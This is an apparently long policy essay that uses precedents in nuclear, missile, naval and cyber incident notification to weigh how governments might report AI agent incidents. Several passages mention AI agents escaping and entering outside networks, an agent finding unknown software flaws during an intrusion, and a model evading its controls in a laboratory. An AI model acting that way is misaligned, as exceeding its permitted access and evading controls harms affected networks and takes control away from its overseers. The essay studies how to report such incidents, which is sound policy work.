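Navies command their own ships, but private companies run most AI agents. An agreement limited to government systems would have the same gap as naval rules that did not cover the Chinese cargo ships in 2009. Advance notice would help only with planned tests, since a developer does not know beforehand that an agent will escape.

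A dispute like the one over patrols could arise in AI. The developers whose agents are known to have entered outside systems in 2026 were American. If one of those agents entered a Chinese network, Beijing might see a channel for reporting such accidents much as it sees rules for American patrols, as cover for continuing something that should stop. A notification would probably be more acceptable if the developer explained what it had changed to prevent another escape.

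## Missile launches and missile accidents

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of accidents that might lead to nuclear war, leaving each government to decide which accidents those were. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, a rule that needs much less interpretation. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along an arc, while a cruise missile flies under power like an aircraft. This difference mattered in 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan.

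### The agreements of 1971 and 1988

The two governments signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* in Washington on 30 September 1971. Each promised to notify the other:

- immediately, of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war
- immediately, if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could lead to nuclear war
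- in advance, of a planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory towards the other country.

As under the 1986 nuclear convention, a government doesn't need to know the cause before it gives notice. But the first two duties depend on its own judgment of the risk of war, and the agreement does not list what the notice must contain. Governments send urgent messages over the hotline between their capitals in "situations requiring prompt clarification", according to text quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

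The Soviet Union gave a warning of this kind in October 1986, when an explosion crippled the missile submarine K-219 in the Atlantic near Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev promptly told Ronald Reagan about the accident and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. This was a great improvement on the Soviet response to Chernobyl five months earlier, but the Americans would probably have spotted a burning submarine on the surface anyway, so the Soviet government revealed little by reporting it.

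The 1988 agreement is much narrower. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes its six short articles. Before launching an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, each government must tell the other the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice is valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require another message. The sender does not have to name the type of missile or explain the test.

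These notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments had agreed to set up a year earlier. Translators and technical experts staff them, so handling a launch notice is routine office work and doesn't require a phone call from a political leader.

For years, the Soviet government had refused to separate such measures from a treaty limiting the weapons themselves. The final negotiations were quick. According to the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviet side accepted the idea of a separate agreement on a Sunday and handed over a draft much like the American one. The foreign ministers signed the text two days later.

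India and Pakistan, and later China and Russia, made launch agreements of their own.

| Agreement | What requires a notice | When | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1971 | Possible nuclear detonations and suspicious warning signals that could lead to war; launches towards the other country | Immediately for incidents; in advance for launches | Each government judges the risk of war |
| US–Soviet, 1988 | ICBM and submarine-launched ballistic missile launches | At least 24 hours before | Shorter-range missiles, cruise missiles and accidents |
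| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least 72 hours before a five-day launch window | Cruise missiles, most submarine-launched missiles and accidents |
| China–Russia, 2009 | Space launches, and ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in certain directions | At least 24 hours before, and again within 48 hours after | Each side may now leave out two launches a year |

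### Launch notices during hostility

In October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia notified the United States of its annual nuclear exercise, Grom. Vladimir Putin had been threatening to use nuclear weapons, and Russian officials were accusing Ukraine of preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb". TRT World's *Russia notifies US of expected 'Grom' nuclear drills* quotes State Department spokesman Ned Price as saying that such notices "ensure we're not taken by surprise".

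On 21 February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Russian foreign ministry said the same day that launch notices would continue, the state news agency TASS reported. In late March, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov appeared to reverse this by saying that Russia had stopped all information exchanges under New START, including warnings of missile tests. ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023) reports that he clarified a day later that Russia would still send the notices required by the 1988 agreement. If launch notices had existed only under New START, Russia would have had no separate agreement under which to continue them.

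In November 2024, Russia warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had sent the warning about 30 minutes ahead, although the 1988 agreement probably did not require one because the missile has an intermediate range. The warning did not help the people of Dnipro, but it let American officers know that the missile was not coming towards them.

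New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The 1988 launch notification agreement has no expiry date, and the State Department confirmed in 2025 that it did not depend on New START. When Russia tested its Sarmat ICBM in May 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had "of course" notified the United States (TASS, *Russia notified US, other countries of Sarmat tests*).

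The evidence that both sides still comply is mostly indirect because they keep the details confidential. Alberque and colleagues rely partly on the fact that neither has accused the other of missing a notice. Both countries have satellites that detect missile launches, so each could notice a missing warning and would have little reason to keep quiet about it. A lack of accusations would be weak evidence about a secret activity.

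Russia has complied less consistently with broader arrangements. The voluntary Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 asks members to notify each other of ballistic missile and space launches. Russia began sending these notices in 2004 but suspended them in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. The United States did not start until 2010 because it had been waiting for a more ambitious joint system with Russia that never came into operation.

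### China's notices to Russia and the United States

Russia wanted an agreement with China because most Chinese ICBM tests travel north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The 2009 agreement therefore requires China to give notice of launches to the west, north-west, north and north-east, and Russia to give notice of launches to the east, north-east, south and south-east. The two governments have extended the agreement until December 2030.

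The agreement lets each side skip advance notice for two launches a year, so it can keep a particularly sensitive test quiet without breaking the rule. This may have made the agreement easier to accept, but a missing notice therefore does not prove a violation. The launch directions it covers are also becoming outdated, because in 2021 China tested a weapon that could reach Russia even if launched in the opposite direction.

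China has no agreement with the United States to give notice of missile launches. Alberque and colleagues think it may fear that American intelligence would learn from a notice when to watch. Even so, on 25 September 2024 China notified the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand before firing an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it.

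Japan's coast guard had received a different warning two days earlier, which mentioned only "space debris" in three areas of sea, according to NZ Herald's *China launch of missile to the South Pacific 'concerning'*. Governments issue such warnings to keep ships and aircraft away from danger. An officer watching for an attack needs to know whether the falling object is a rocket stage or a dummy nuclear warhead, but a ship's captain doesn't need to know this.

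On 6 July 2026 China fired a missile from a submarine into the South Pacific, and China and the United States argued over how much notice China had given. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) reports that the United States and Japan got a few hours' notice and Australia got about 23 hours. An American official later told a disarmament conference that countries had received "only two hours' notice at best", which conflicts with the Australian figure. Mint's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reports that China's representative said the notice was sufficient.

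No agreed deadline existed to settle this. Rodgers and colleagues say the Hague Code requires 24 hours' notice, but Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, explains that its members have only recommended that period privately. Either way, China does not belong to the code. In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of all ballistic missile tests. Russia's foreign ministry rejected the appeal as untenable, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), although Russia has accepted the same minimum in its agreements with the United States and China.

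The American complaint was reasonable, since ships and airlines may need more than two hours to change course. But a two-hour warning may be enough to show that a launch is not an attack, if it reaches the right people.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian officers mistook it for a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president with his military commanders. The rocket came down near Svalbard, well away from Russia. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the alarm was.

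In December, Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the message never reached the radar crews. Although Norwegian officials had done what other governments expected, the officers who needed the information still had to guess. The notice covered several weeks, so even if the crews had received it, they would have needed to keep it at hand throughout.

The 1988 agreement did not apply, because Norway was not a party and the rocket was not a weapon. The 1971 agreement came closer to applying. A Russian warning system had detected an object that officers could not identify and thought might be an attack, and the second duty describes almost exactly that situation. There appears to be no public record that Moscow contacted Washington. An officer with a few minutes to decide may hesitate to ask the suspected attacker for an explanation, especially since asking reveals what his radar can detect.

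The scare strengthened the case for sharing more information. In June 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would exchange data from their early-warning systems around the clock. The centre would eventually have covered other countries' launches too, so a Russian officer puzzled by a Norwegian rocket could have asked an American colleague in the same building. It never opened, which Alberque and colleagues blame on disputes over funding, liability, taxes and American missile defences.

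Other remedies besides a shared building were possible. Russia could have passed the Norwegian letter to its own radar station, and regular test messages might have revealed that nobody was passing messages on. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal likewise reached the correct agency but sat unread.

### India's accidental launch into Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and both have nuclear weapons. Their October 2005 agreement requires each to warn the other before testing a ballistic missile, through their foreign ministries and embassies. Test sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the border, and impact points at least 75 kilometres from it. Officials on both sides have told Alberque and colleagues that the other side failed to report some tests.

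India and Pakistan both knew that their agreement left out cruise missiles. Pakistan had tested its first Babur cruise missile in August 2005 without telling India, and pointed out that the planned agreement covered only ballistic missiles.

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile crossed into Pakistan. It flew about 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in under four minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody, but damaged some property. Pakistan's air force tracked it but could not have known in time what it carried or whether others would follow.

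India did not use the military hotline that the two countries had kept since 1971. Pakistan's military announced the crash on 10 March, and India publicly accepted responsibility only the next day. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return, but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. India could have called to tell Pakistan within minutes that no attack was under way.

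India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had fired the missile. It called the accident "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry. Pakistan wanted a joint investigation instead, and asked:

- why India had not told it immediately
- what path the missile had taken, and why it had turned into Pakistan
- whether it had a self-destruct mechanism, and why this had not worked
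- why a missile under maintenance had been ready to launch
- whether the armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling it.

In August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers after finding that they had not followed standard procedures. This made the original explanation of a technical malfunction look incomplete at best. Pakistan rejected the findings and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry. The US State Department had said in March that it saw no sign of anything but an accident, but Alberque and colleagues report that some Pakistani leaders still maintain that India launched the missile deliberately.

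### What better wording could have changed

Even if the 2005 agreement had included cruise missiles, it would not have covered an accidental launch, because it applies to flight tests and nobody can give 72 hours' notice of an accident. India and Pakistan had a separate agreement on accidents, from 2007, but it concerned nuclear weapons. A 1991 agreement required each side to investigate accidental airspace violations and report the results without delay, but it was written mainly for aircraft.

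The Lahore memorandum of 1999 had the broadest wording and came closest to covering the BrahMos launch. In it, India and Pakistan promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident" that could create a risk of nuclear war. A missile flying from one nuclear power into another surely fits that description, but India could still have replied that an unarmed missile created no such risk, and the memorandum left that judgement to India. India did not call Pakistan under either the broad rule or the narrower ones, although the hotline was available.

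A precise rule suits a planned launch because the government knows the date, the type of missile and the target area, and its rival can often detect an unannounced launch. Notice also reveals little that the rival would not soon learn from its satellites. Accidents rarely meet these conditions, so a precise rule for them is more likely to help if it depends on something the responsible government can recognize at once, whatever the equipment or cause. A rule covering "any missile that crosses the border" would have applied to the BrahMos within seconds. India might still have stayed silent, but it could not have argued that the rule did not apply.

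The same choice arises with AI. A computing threshold like California's could exclude a small agent, much as the 2005 agreement did not cover a cruise missile. A duty to report any agent found to have entered a computer system in the other country would avoid that gap. A broader duty to report "unexplained" incidents would still help with accidents that nobody thought to list, though a government that wanted to say nothing could evade it more easily.

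## Cyber incidents: contact points and hotlines between rivals

Computer intrusions are the closest precedent for AI incidents. They mostly affect networks that companies own, and the victim often can't tell who is responsible. Governments both suffer intrusions and carry them out, and ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, calls states "coy" about their own operations. A government asked about an intrusion may therefore know who was responsible and have good reason to hide it. Since 2013 the United States has set up special lines for cyber incidents with Russia and China, and it has used the one with Russia in a serious dispute.

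### Cybersecurity and information security

Western governments usually talk about cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers, networks and data. Russia and China prefer the term "information security", which also covers content. In their view, a foreign website that encourages separatists can threaten a state's security much as a computer virus in a power station can. In 2011 they and two Central Asian countries proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations under which governments would promise to help curb information that incites extremism or undermines another country's political stability. Western governments saw this as an excuse for censorship.

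The disagreement affects what officials might use an incident channel for. One government could report an attack on a hospital, and the other could ask for help taking down a news site.

Negotiators have mostly worked around the problem by using the neutral phrase "information and communications technologies", or ICTs. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia* (2013) refers to threats "to or in the use of" ICTs. A network attack is a threat to ICTs, and hostile propaganda could count as a threat in their use, so each side could find its own concern in the wording.

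The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia but not China, agreed on 11 voluntary cyber measures in December 2013 and added five in 2016. Under these measures, members name contact points and consult each other to prevent misunderstandings. They also exchange national lists of cyber terms with explanations, but left a common glossary as a longer-term aim. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a paper from the Berlin think tank interface, describes it as useful that regional bodies like the OSCE bring together both friendly countries and neighbours with strained relations.

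Much the same happened at the UN, where a working group on ICT security met from 2021 to 2025. Argentina, Iran and a few others wanted shared terminology, but other delegations objected that negotiating it would take a long time and fail. The group settled for inviting governments to share their national views on technical terms (Dominioni 2026, *Confidence-building measures*).

Neither organization needed a common definition, because its measures were voluntary. Governments had no duty to report incidents, so it mattered little that they would have disagreed about what such a duty covered. A binding treaty would make that disagreement harder to avoid, and Russia still wants one. At the UN in July 2026, its delegation again called for legally binding agreements on "international information security", according to *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026) by NAMIB,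 a Russian association.

### Three lines between Washington and Moscow

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three ways to communicate about cyber incidents. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes them:

| Channel | Who uses it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Link between computer emergency response teams | Technical staff at the US Department of Homeland Security and their Russian counterparts | Regular exchange of technical signs of attacks that seem to come from the other country |
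| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | The US State Department and the Russian Defence Ministry, around the clock | Formal questions about incidents of national concern |
| Secure voice line | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Managing a crisis |

This division of labour was sensible because technicians could exchange information about a suspicious program without involving senior officials, and officials could ask a formal question without involving a president. The two governments also saved time by using the nuclear centres, which already had staff on duty at night to handle notices of missile launches.

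The presidents also set up a working group, which first met in Washington that November. A few months later Russia seized Crimea, and the United States suspended the commission the group belonged to. The lines remained, but the two sides lost the regular meetings where they could have discussed how to use them.

Communication between the US and Russia about cyber incidents was tested in 2016, when Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and probed American election systems. Obama raised the matter with Putin in person in September. On 7 October US agencies publicly blamed the Russian government, and Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning from Obama of severe economic consequences. About a week later the ambassador brought Putin's reply, which Rice described to the Senate Intelligence Committee as "denial and obfuscation".

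On 31 October, eight days before the election, the United States sent Russia a message through the nuclear centres. NBC News reported that the message invoked international law, including the law of armed conflict, and said, "We will hold Russia to those standards." The system, which the press called the "Red Phone", carries emails and attachments. According to a Washington Post column cited by VOA, the Americans used a template designed for crisis communication.

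The Senate committee knew of eight messages in this exchange, four from each side, but only three had any substance. The United States followed its first message with more technical information about the hacking. Russia denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it.

The line worked technically, since the messages arrived and Russia answered them. But the two governments had created it to ask about incidents that one of them didn't understand, and by late October the Americans had already made up their minds. Russia's denial was also of little use as evidence because it included nothing the Americans could check.

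American officials differed somewhat on the purpose of the message. Rice saw it as a way to address Russia's frequent complaint that the United States was not using official channels, and did not regard it as an escalation. But another official, quoted by Lawfare, said that the choice of channel "was part of the messaging", which suggests that the administration chose a rarely used line partly to show Moscow that the matter was serious.

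In November, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the Russian activity "seemed to have curtailed", as CyberScoop reported. If he was right, the message of 31 October may have helped. But by then Russia had also received a warning from Obama in person, a written warning through its ambassador and a public accusation, so nobody can tell which of the four mattered.

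The episode also shows how hard it is to keep content out of a cyber dispute. The United States had long resisted the idea that information itself could threaten a state's security. Yet one of its main complaints in 2016 was that Russia had arranged the publication of stolen emails to influence voters.

### The 2015 agreement with China

In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from stolen American trade secrets. Xi was due in Washington in September, and China sent Meng Jianzhu, a very senior Communist Party official, to negotiate a way out, as Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, recount. The result was an agreement announced on 25 September 2015. According to The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two governments promised to:

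- respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity
- cooperate in investigating cybercrime and stopping attacks from their territory, and report back on the results where appropriate
- neither conduct nor knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage
- hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, with a hotline for problems that arose along the way.

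Each government published its own account of the Obama-Xi agreements, as with the AI channel in 2026. *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* (McConnell, 2015) calls these accounts "parallel statements".

Each government promised to answer the other's questions, but not to tell the other about an intrusion it had not noticed. This is weaker than a duty to notify, but much easier to check, because the government that asked knows when it asked and whether it got a reply. The regular review gave ministers a chance to complain about late or useless replies. A similar duty would help with an AI agent only if the affected government had noticed it, as in the imaginary intrusion into a Chinese health portal, where Beijing detects an agent and Washington has to find out whose it is.

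The hotline took more than a year to set up. The United States and China agreed at their first dialogue, in December 2015, to establish it and hold a joint exercise, according to USITO's *US and China Hold Cyber Dialogue*. In June 2016 they settled its scope and procedures and planned a test before September (The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016)). They welcomed its launch in December 2016, six weeks before Obama left office.

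By then the dialogue was producing fairly practical work. The Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) lists status reports on shared criminal cases, a proposal to regularly exchange malware samples and malicious network addresses, and a plan for each side to tell the other whether the information was useful. Both sides also "decided to continue to use" the hotline, which implies that someone had already used it, but there appears to be no public account of a particular call.

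The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met on 4 October 2017. There seems to be no public record of a second meeting.

### Why the intrusions fell and came back

The promise not to steal trade secrets is the best-studied part of the agreement, because private security companies were counting Chinese intrusions before and after it. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, examined 72 groups that FireEye believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 onward, 182 of them in American networks. The groups had more than 70 intrusions under way in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

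The agreement does not explain the start of the fall, which came in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promises. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Chinese officials wanted to avoid embarrassing him. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one of several causes.

American pressure is one plausible explanation for the decline in Chinese hacking. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking companies, the first such charges against foreign officials, and the decline began soon afterwards. Some in the Obama administration took this as proof that their methods had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. But the indictments came while Xi Jinping was taking control of China's scattered cyber forces and running a campaign against corruption. The Strategist,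 an Australian policy site, suggests that some army hackers may have been "moonlighting", stealing secrets for private gain. If so, Xi had his own reasons to stop them. The timing fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Chinese hackers may instead have become harder to detect. Segal and Laskai describe a shift of work from easily detected army units to more skilled operators at the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly on its customers' networks. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* calls it "virtually impossible" to know the true number.

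The fall was probably real, at least in part. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), accused China of breaking the agreement but also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. Joyce had access to far more intelligence than FireEye and little reason to understate China's attacks.

By then several security companies had reported new Chinese attacks on American businesses. Segal and Laskai give two explanations for why the attacks resumed. China may never have intended to stop, and may have used the agreement to get credit for a reorganization it was planning anyway. Or it may have lost interest in keeping its promise once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies. They note that Chinese hacking increased in Southeast Asia in 2015 while it fell in the United States, which suggests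 China's restraint depended on what it wanted from Washington at the time.

The wording also gave China some leeway, because it prohibited theft for commercial advantage but not spying for national security. American officials wanted this exception because their own agencies spy. A hacker who copies the design of a navigation system could be working for the navy, a shipbuilder or both. FireEye often saw such thefts and could not classify them without knowing who used the data. A rule on AI incidents that depended on the purpose of an intrusion would have the same weakness.

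### The UN's directory of contacts

Most countries have no cyber hotline with a rival. The UN opened a global directory of contact points for these countries on 9 May 2024. By then, 92 governments, a little under half the UN's membership, had nominated officials, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). Governments can name both diplomatic and technical contacts.

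The directory took a long time to agree on. UN experts first recommended exchanging national contact points in 2013 and proposed a directory in 2015. Dominioni reports that a few governments, including those of the United States and China, were hesitant when the working group took it up in 2022. Concerns about the directory included cost, overlap with existing networks and national sovereignty. The group made progress by working on it step by step, and ideas such as exercises became easier to accept once they were a way to make the directory work.

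In an emergency, an out-of-date contact list would be worse than none. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, had warned in a survey that contact details go out of date and that only a few of the organizations running such lists test them. The UN therefore sends "ping" tests, emails asking each contact to confirm receipt within 24 hours. OpenAI's message about the Australian Medicare portal sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours, so that inbox would have failed the test. A reply to a ping shows that somebody reads the mail, but not that they can get an answer from an intelligence agency.

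In March 2025 the UN ran its first simulated incident for the contacts and showed governments an example of a standard message. Governments have still not agreed on a template, even a voluntary one. In July 2026 Côte d'Ivoire told the UN that any template should be simple enough not to slow people down in an emergency, according to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Some governments have also opposed using the directory to pass political judgement on other countries' behaviour. Barring this use would exclude messages like the American one of October 2016. That would probably be for the better, because officials may stop opening messages promptly if most of them are accusations.

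There appears to be no public record of a government using the directory in a real incident, though some may have done so privately. At the July meeting, Argentina's delegate said the directory's success would depend not only on regular tests but also on governments trusting it enough to use it. Tonga said established relationships with partners had brought rapid help during a recent attack on its health system, but it did not credit the directory. Vanuatu pointed out that in small countries the same few officials handle the UN directory as well as a separate cybercrime network, regional arrangements and direct links between technical teams.

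The directory now belongs to the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on ICT security that began work in 2026. The forum will meet every year and review its work every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* observes that some governments in the forum still want to carry out the existing voluntary rules, while others want new ones. Two smaller groups are due to meet on 7–11 December, and Brazil has suggested that one of them work on the directory (interface's *From Launch to Delivery*).

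The European Union sees the directory as something to use "when other means are lacking" (EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026)). The United States and China have other means, so the directory may do little for them. It could be more useful to the many countries whose hospitals or ministries might find a foreign AI agent in their networks and have nobody to contact. An AI developer would still need a government to pass on its message, because the directory lists only governments. According to Dominioni, China and the United States were wary of proposals to give private organizations specific roles, such as contact points of their own.

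### What a report gives away

A government that reports an intrusion also reveals something about its defences. Suppose the hospital's government sends its rival a list of the times and network addresses at which it saw the AI agent. If the rival was behind the intrusion, it can compare the list with its own records to learn which of the agent's steps the hospital detected, how quickly it detected them, and which steps nobody noticed. Next time it can use only the methods that went unnoticed.

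The danger is greater if the report describes the software flaw the agent used to get in. Thousands of other hospitals may run the same software. Until its maker releases a fix and they install it, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it against them, including the government that received the report.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make or supply network products there to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. A Chinese company could therefore warn an American software firm about an unpublished flaw in the firm's product, but could not give the details to an American hospital that uses it.

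In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a dangerous flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on many servers, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well. Early reports can help Chinese officials protect the country's networks, but they could also give its hackers flaws to exploit. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, since it could not see what happened to the reports inside the government.

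American agencies keep some flaws secret too. Officials from several departments weigh a flaw's value for spying against the risk to everyone who uses the software, then decide whether to tell its maker, under rules the White House published in 2017. The NSA exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told Microsoft only after the agency's hacking tools had leaked. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool that used the flaw. A month later, the WannaCry attack, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, used the tool to spread around the world and disrupted dozens of hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many hospitals had not installed it.

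The Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws to the government, while the American procedure lets the government keep some known flaws secret. An official deciding whether to send details to the other side would worry about either, because the recipient might want to protect its hospitals and still pass the information to its spies.

The UN working group considered making the disclosure of flaws one of its confidence-building measures. China supported the idea, arguing that disclosure could reduce the risk of escalation during an incident. The group did not adopt it as a separate measure but included guidance on disclosure elsewhere in its work. Some governments also suggested common technical standards such as the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share information. Security teams that trust each other use these labels every day, but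 the labels would not stop an intelligence agency from sharing the information more widely.

A state can reduce the risk by choosing carefully what to put in its first message. The network addresses an intruder used are relatively safe to send, because a guilty recipient already knows them and an innocent one needs them to search its own records. Sending them still reveals that the victim has noticed the intrusion, and perhaps how. The state can send the description of a software flaw to the software's maker first, and to the rival after most users have installed the fix.

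AI makes this order more important and harder to follow. Agents can discover previously unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did in JFrog's software during the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A government that reports such an incident might reveal a flaw that could be used against its own hospitals as well as its rival's. But if other copies of the agent are still running, the rival may need to know about the flaw before there is a fix, so that it can at least disconnect the affected machines.

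## Why states reported when nobody could compel them

The agreements on nuclear accidents, outbreaks, naval encounters, missiles and cyber incidents gave no government a practical way to force another to report. Some governments reported anyway, while others stayed silent under much the same rules. This table compares the main cases on features that might explain the difference.

| Case | Threshold | Could others detect the event? | Cost of reporting or complying | Benefit to the reporter | Regular meetings or contact | Outcome |
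|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents, 1986 convention | Vague | Usually, if radiation crossed a border | Blame, sometimes military secrets | Help, credit for candour | IAEA exercises | Japan reported in 2011; nobody admitted the 2017 ruthenium release |
| Disease outbreaks, 2005 regulations | Four questions and a short list | Often, through leaks and travellers | Travel and trade bans | Medical help | Yearly, through WHO | South Africa reported quickly; leaks revealed the Wuhan outbreak |
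| US–Soviet naval encounters, 1972 | General rules, no set distance | Always | Low | Safer crews | Yearly | Fewer incidents |
| US–China naval and air encounters, 1998 | None | Always | For China, seeming to accept American patrols | Safer crews | Yearly, with interruptions | Little help after the 2001 collision |
| US–Soviet launch notices, 1988 | Precise | Almost always, by satellite | Low | Rival does not mistake a test for an attack | Staff on duty around the clock | Notices continued during the war in Ukraine |
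| Indian missile accident, 2022 | Broad, left to India's judgement | Yes, by radar | Embarrassment | Less risk of retaliation | A hotline, which India did not use | India admitted the accident after two days |
| US–Russian cyber lines, 2013 | Vague | The intrusion often, the culprit less often | High for a guilty government | Small for a guilty government | Ended in 2014 | Russia replied in 2016 with denials |
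| US–China cyber agreement, 2015 | Unclear line between commercial theft and spying | Partly | Giving up stolen trade secrets | No sanctions | Twice a year at first | Intrusions fell, then rose again |

The eight cases are a small, non-random sample of well-known episodes that left records. Accidents that governments successfully hid can't appear in the table, so it probably makes concealment look harder than it is. Several features also tend to occur together. For example, launch notices have a precise threshold, satellites can verify them, and they place little burden on the sender. The table can't show which of these keeps states sending them.

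A precise threshold does not seem to be necessary for reporting. Japan reported the Fukushima accident under a rule that several delegations had called too vague, and the American and Soviet navies managed without agreeing on a distance. Precision does not guarantee reporting either, since Indian and Pakistani officials each say that the other side failed to report some ballistic missile tests. Independent detection fits the outcomes better, but the ruthenium cloud and the Indian missile are exceptions. Hundreds of instruments detected the cloud and nobody admitted releasing it, while Pakistan tracked the missile in flight and India still took two days to acknowledge it.

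### A model of the decision

Some simple arithmetic helps to show how detection and cost work together. Suppose a government has had an accident and knows it. Reporting brings a direct benefit *b*, such as help with containment, and a cost *c*, such as embarrassment or lost secrets. If the government stays silent, others find out with probability *p*, and it then suffers a loss *L*. Reporting is worth *b* − *c* and silence is worth −*pL* on average, so a government that weighed nothing else would report when

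*b* + *pL* > *c*.

The numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. With *b* = 3, *L* = 20 and *c* = 10, the government reports if the chance of discovery is above 35 percent. Changing one value at a time moves that figure a good deal:

| Change | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Benefit of reporting doubles to 6 | 20% |
| Cost of reporting halves to 5 | 10% |
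| Loss from exposure doubles to 40 | 17.5% |
| Loss from exposure falls to 5 | Even certain discovery is not enough |

An enforcement clause would work by raising *L*. But *L* matters only if somebody discovers the concealment, so penalties deter concealment least when events are easiest to hide. If a model evades its controls inside a laboratory and outsiders have a 2 percent chance of learning about it, *L* would have to exceed 350, or 35 times the cost of reporting, to make reporting worthwhile. Two nuclear powers are not going to agree on a penalty that large. But if the benefit of reporting exceeds the cost, reporting is worthwhile even when nobody could ever find out.

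The model explains most of the cases in the table. Gorbachev's 1986 warning about the burning submarine K-219 did the Soviet Union little harm and concerned something the Americans would probably have seen anyway. The ruthenium case resembles the last row of the arithmetic, because the cloud was harmless and Russia could keep denying everything, so exposure had few consequences. South Africa's report on Omicron led to expensive travel bans, but silence would not have hidden the variant for long, since it was already in the Netherlands and other laboratories would soon have found it. South African scientists may also have thought that reporting was right, a motive the model leaves out.

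India's silence in 2022 does not fit this model. Pakistan was certain to discover the missile and might have fired one back, so calling immediately should have been an easy decision. One explanation is that in the model, a government is a single person who knows everything. In India, an air force unit knew first, and officials then had to establish what had happened, tell ministers and agree on what to say. The choice that evening was whether to call immediately or wait until the facts were clearer, and waiting can look cautious to each official involved.

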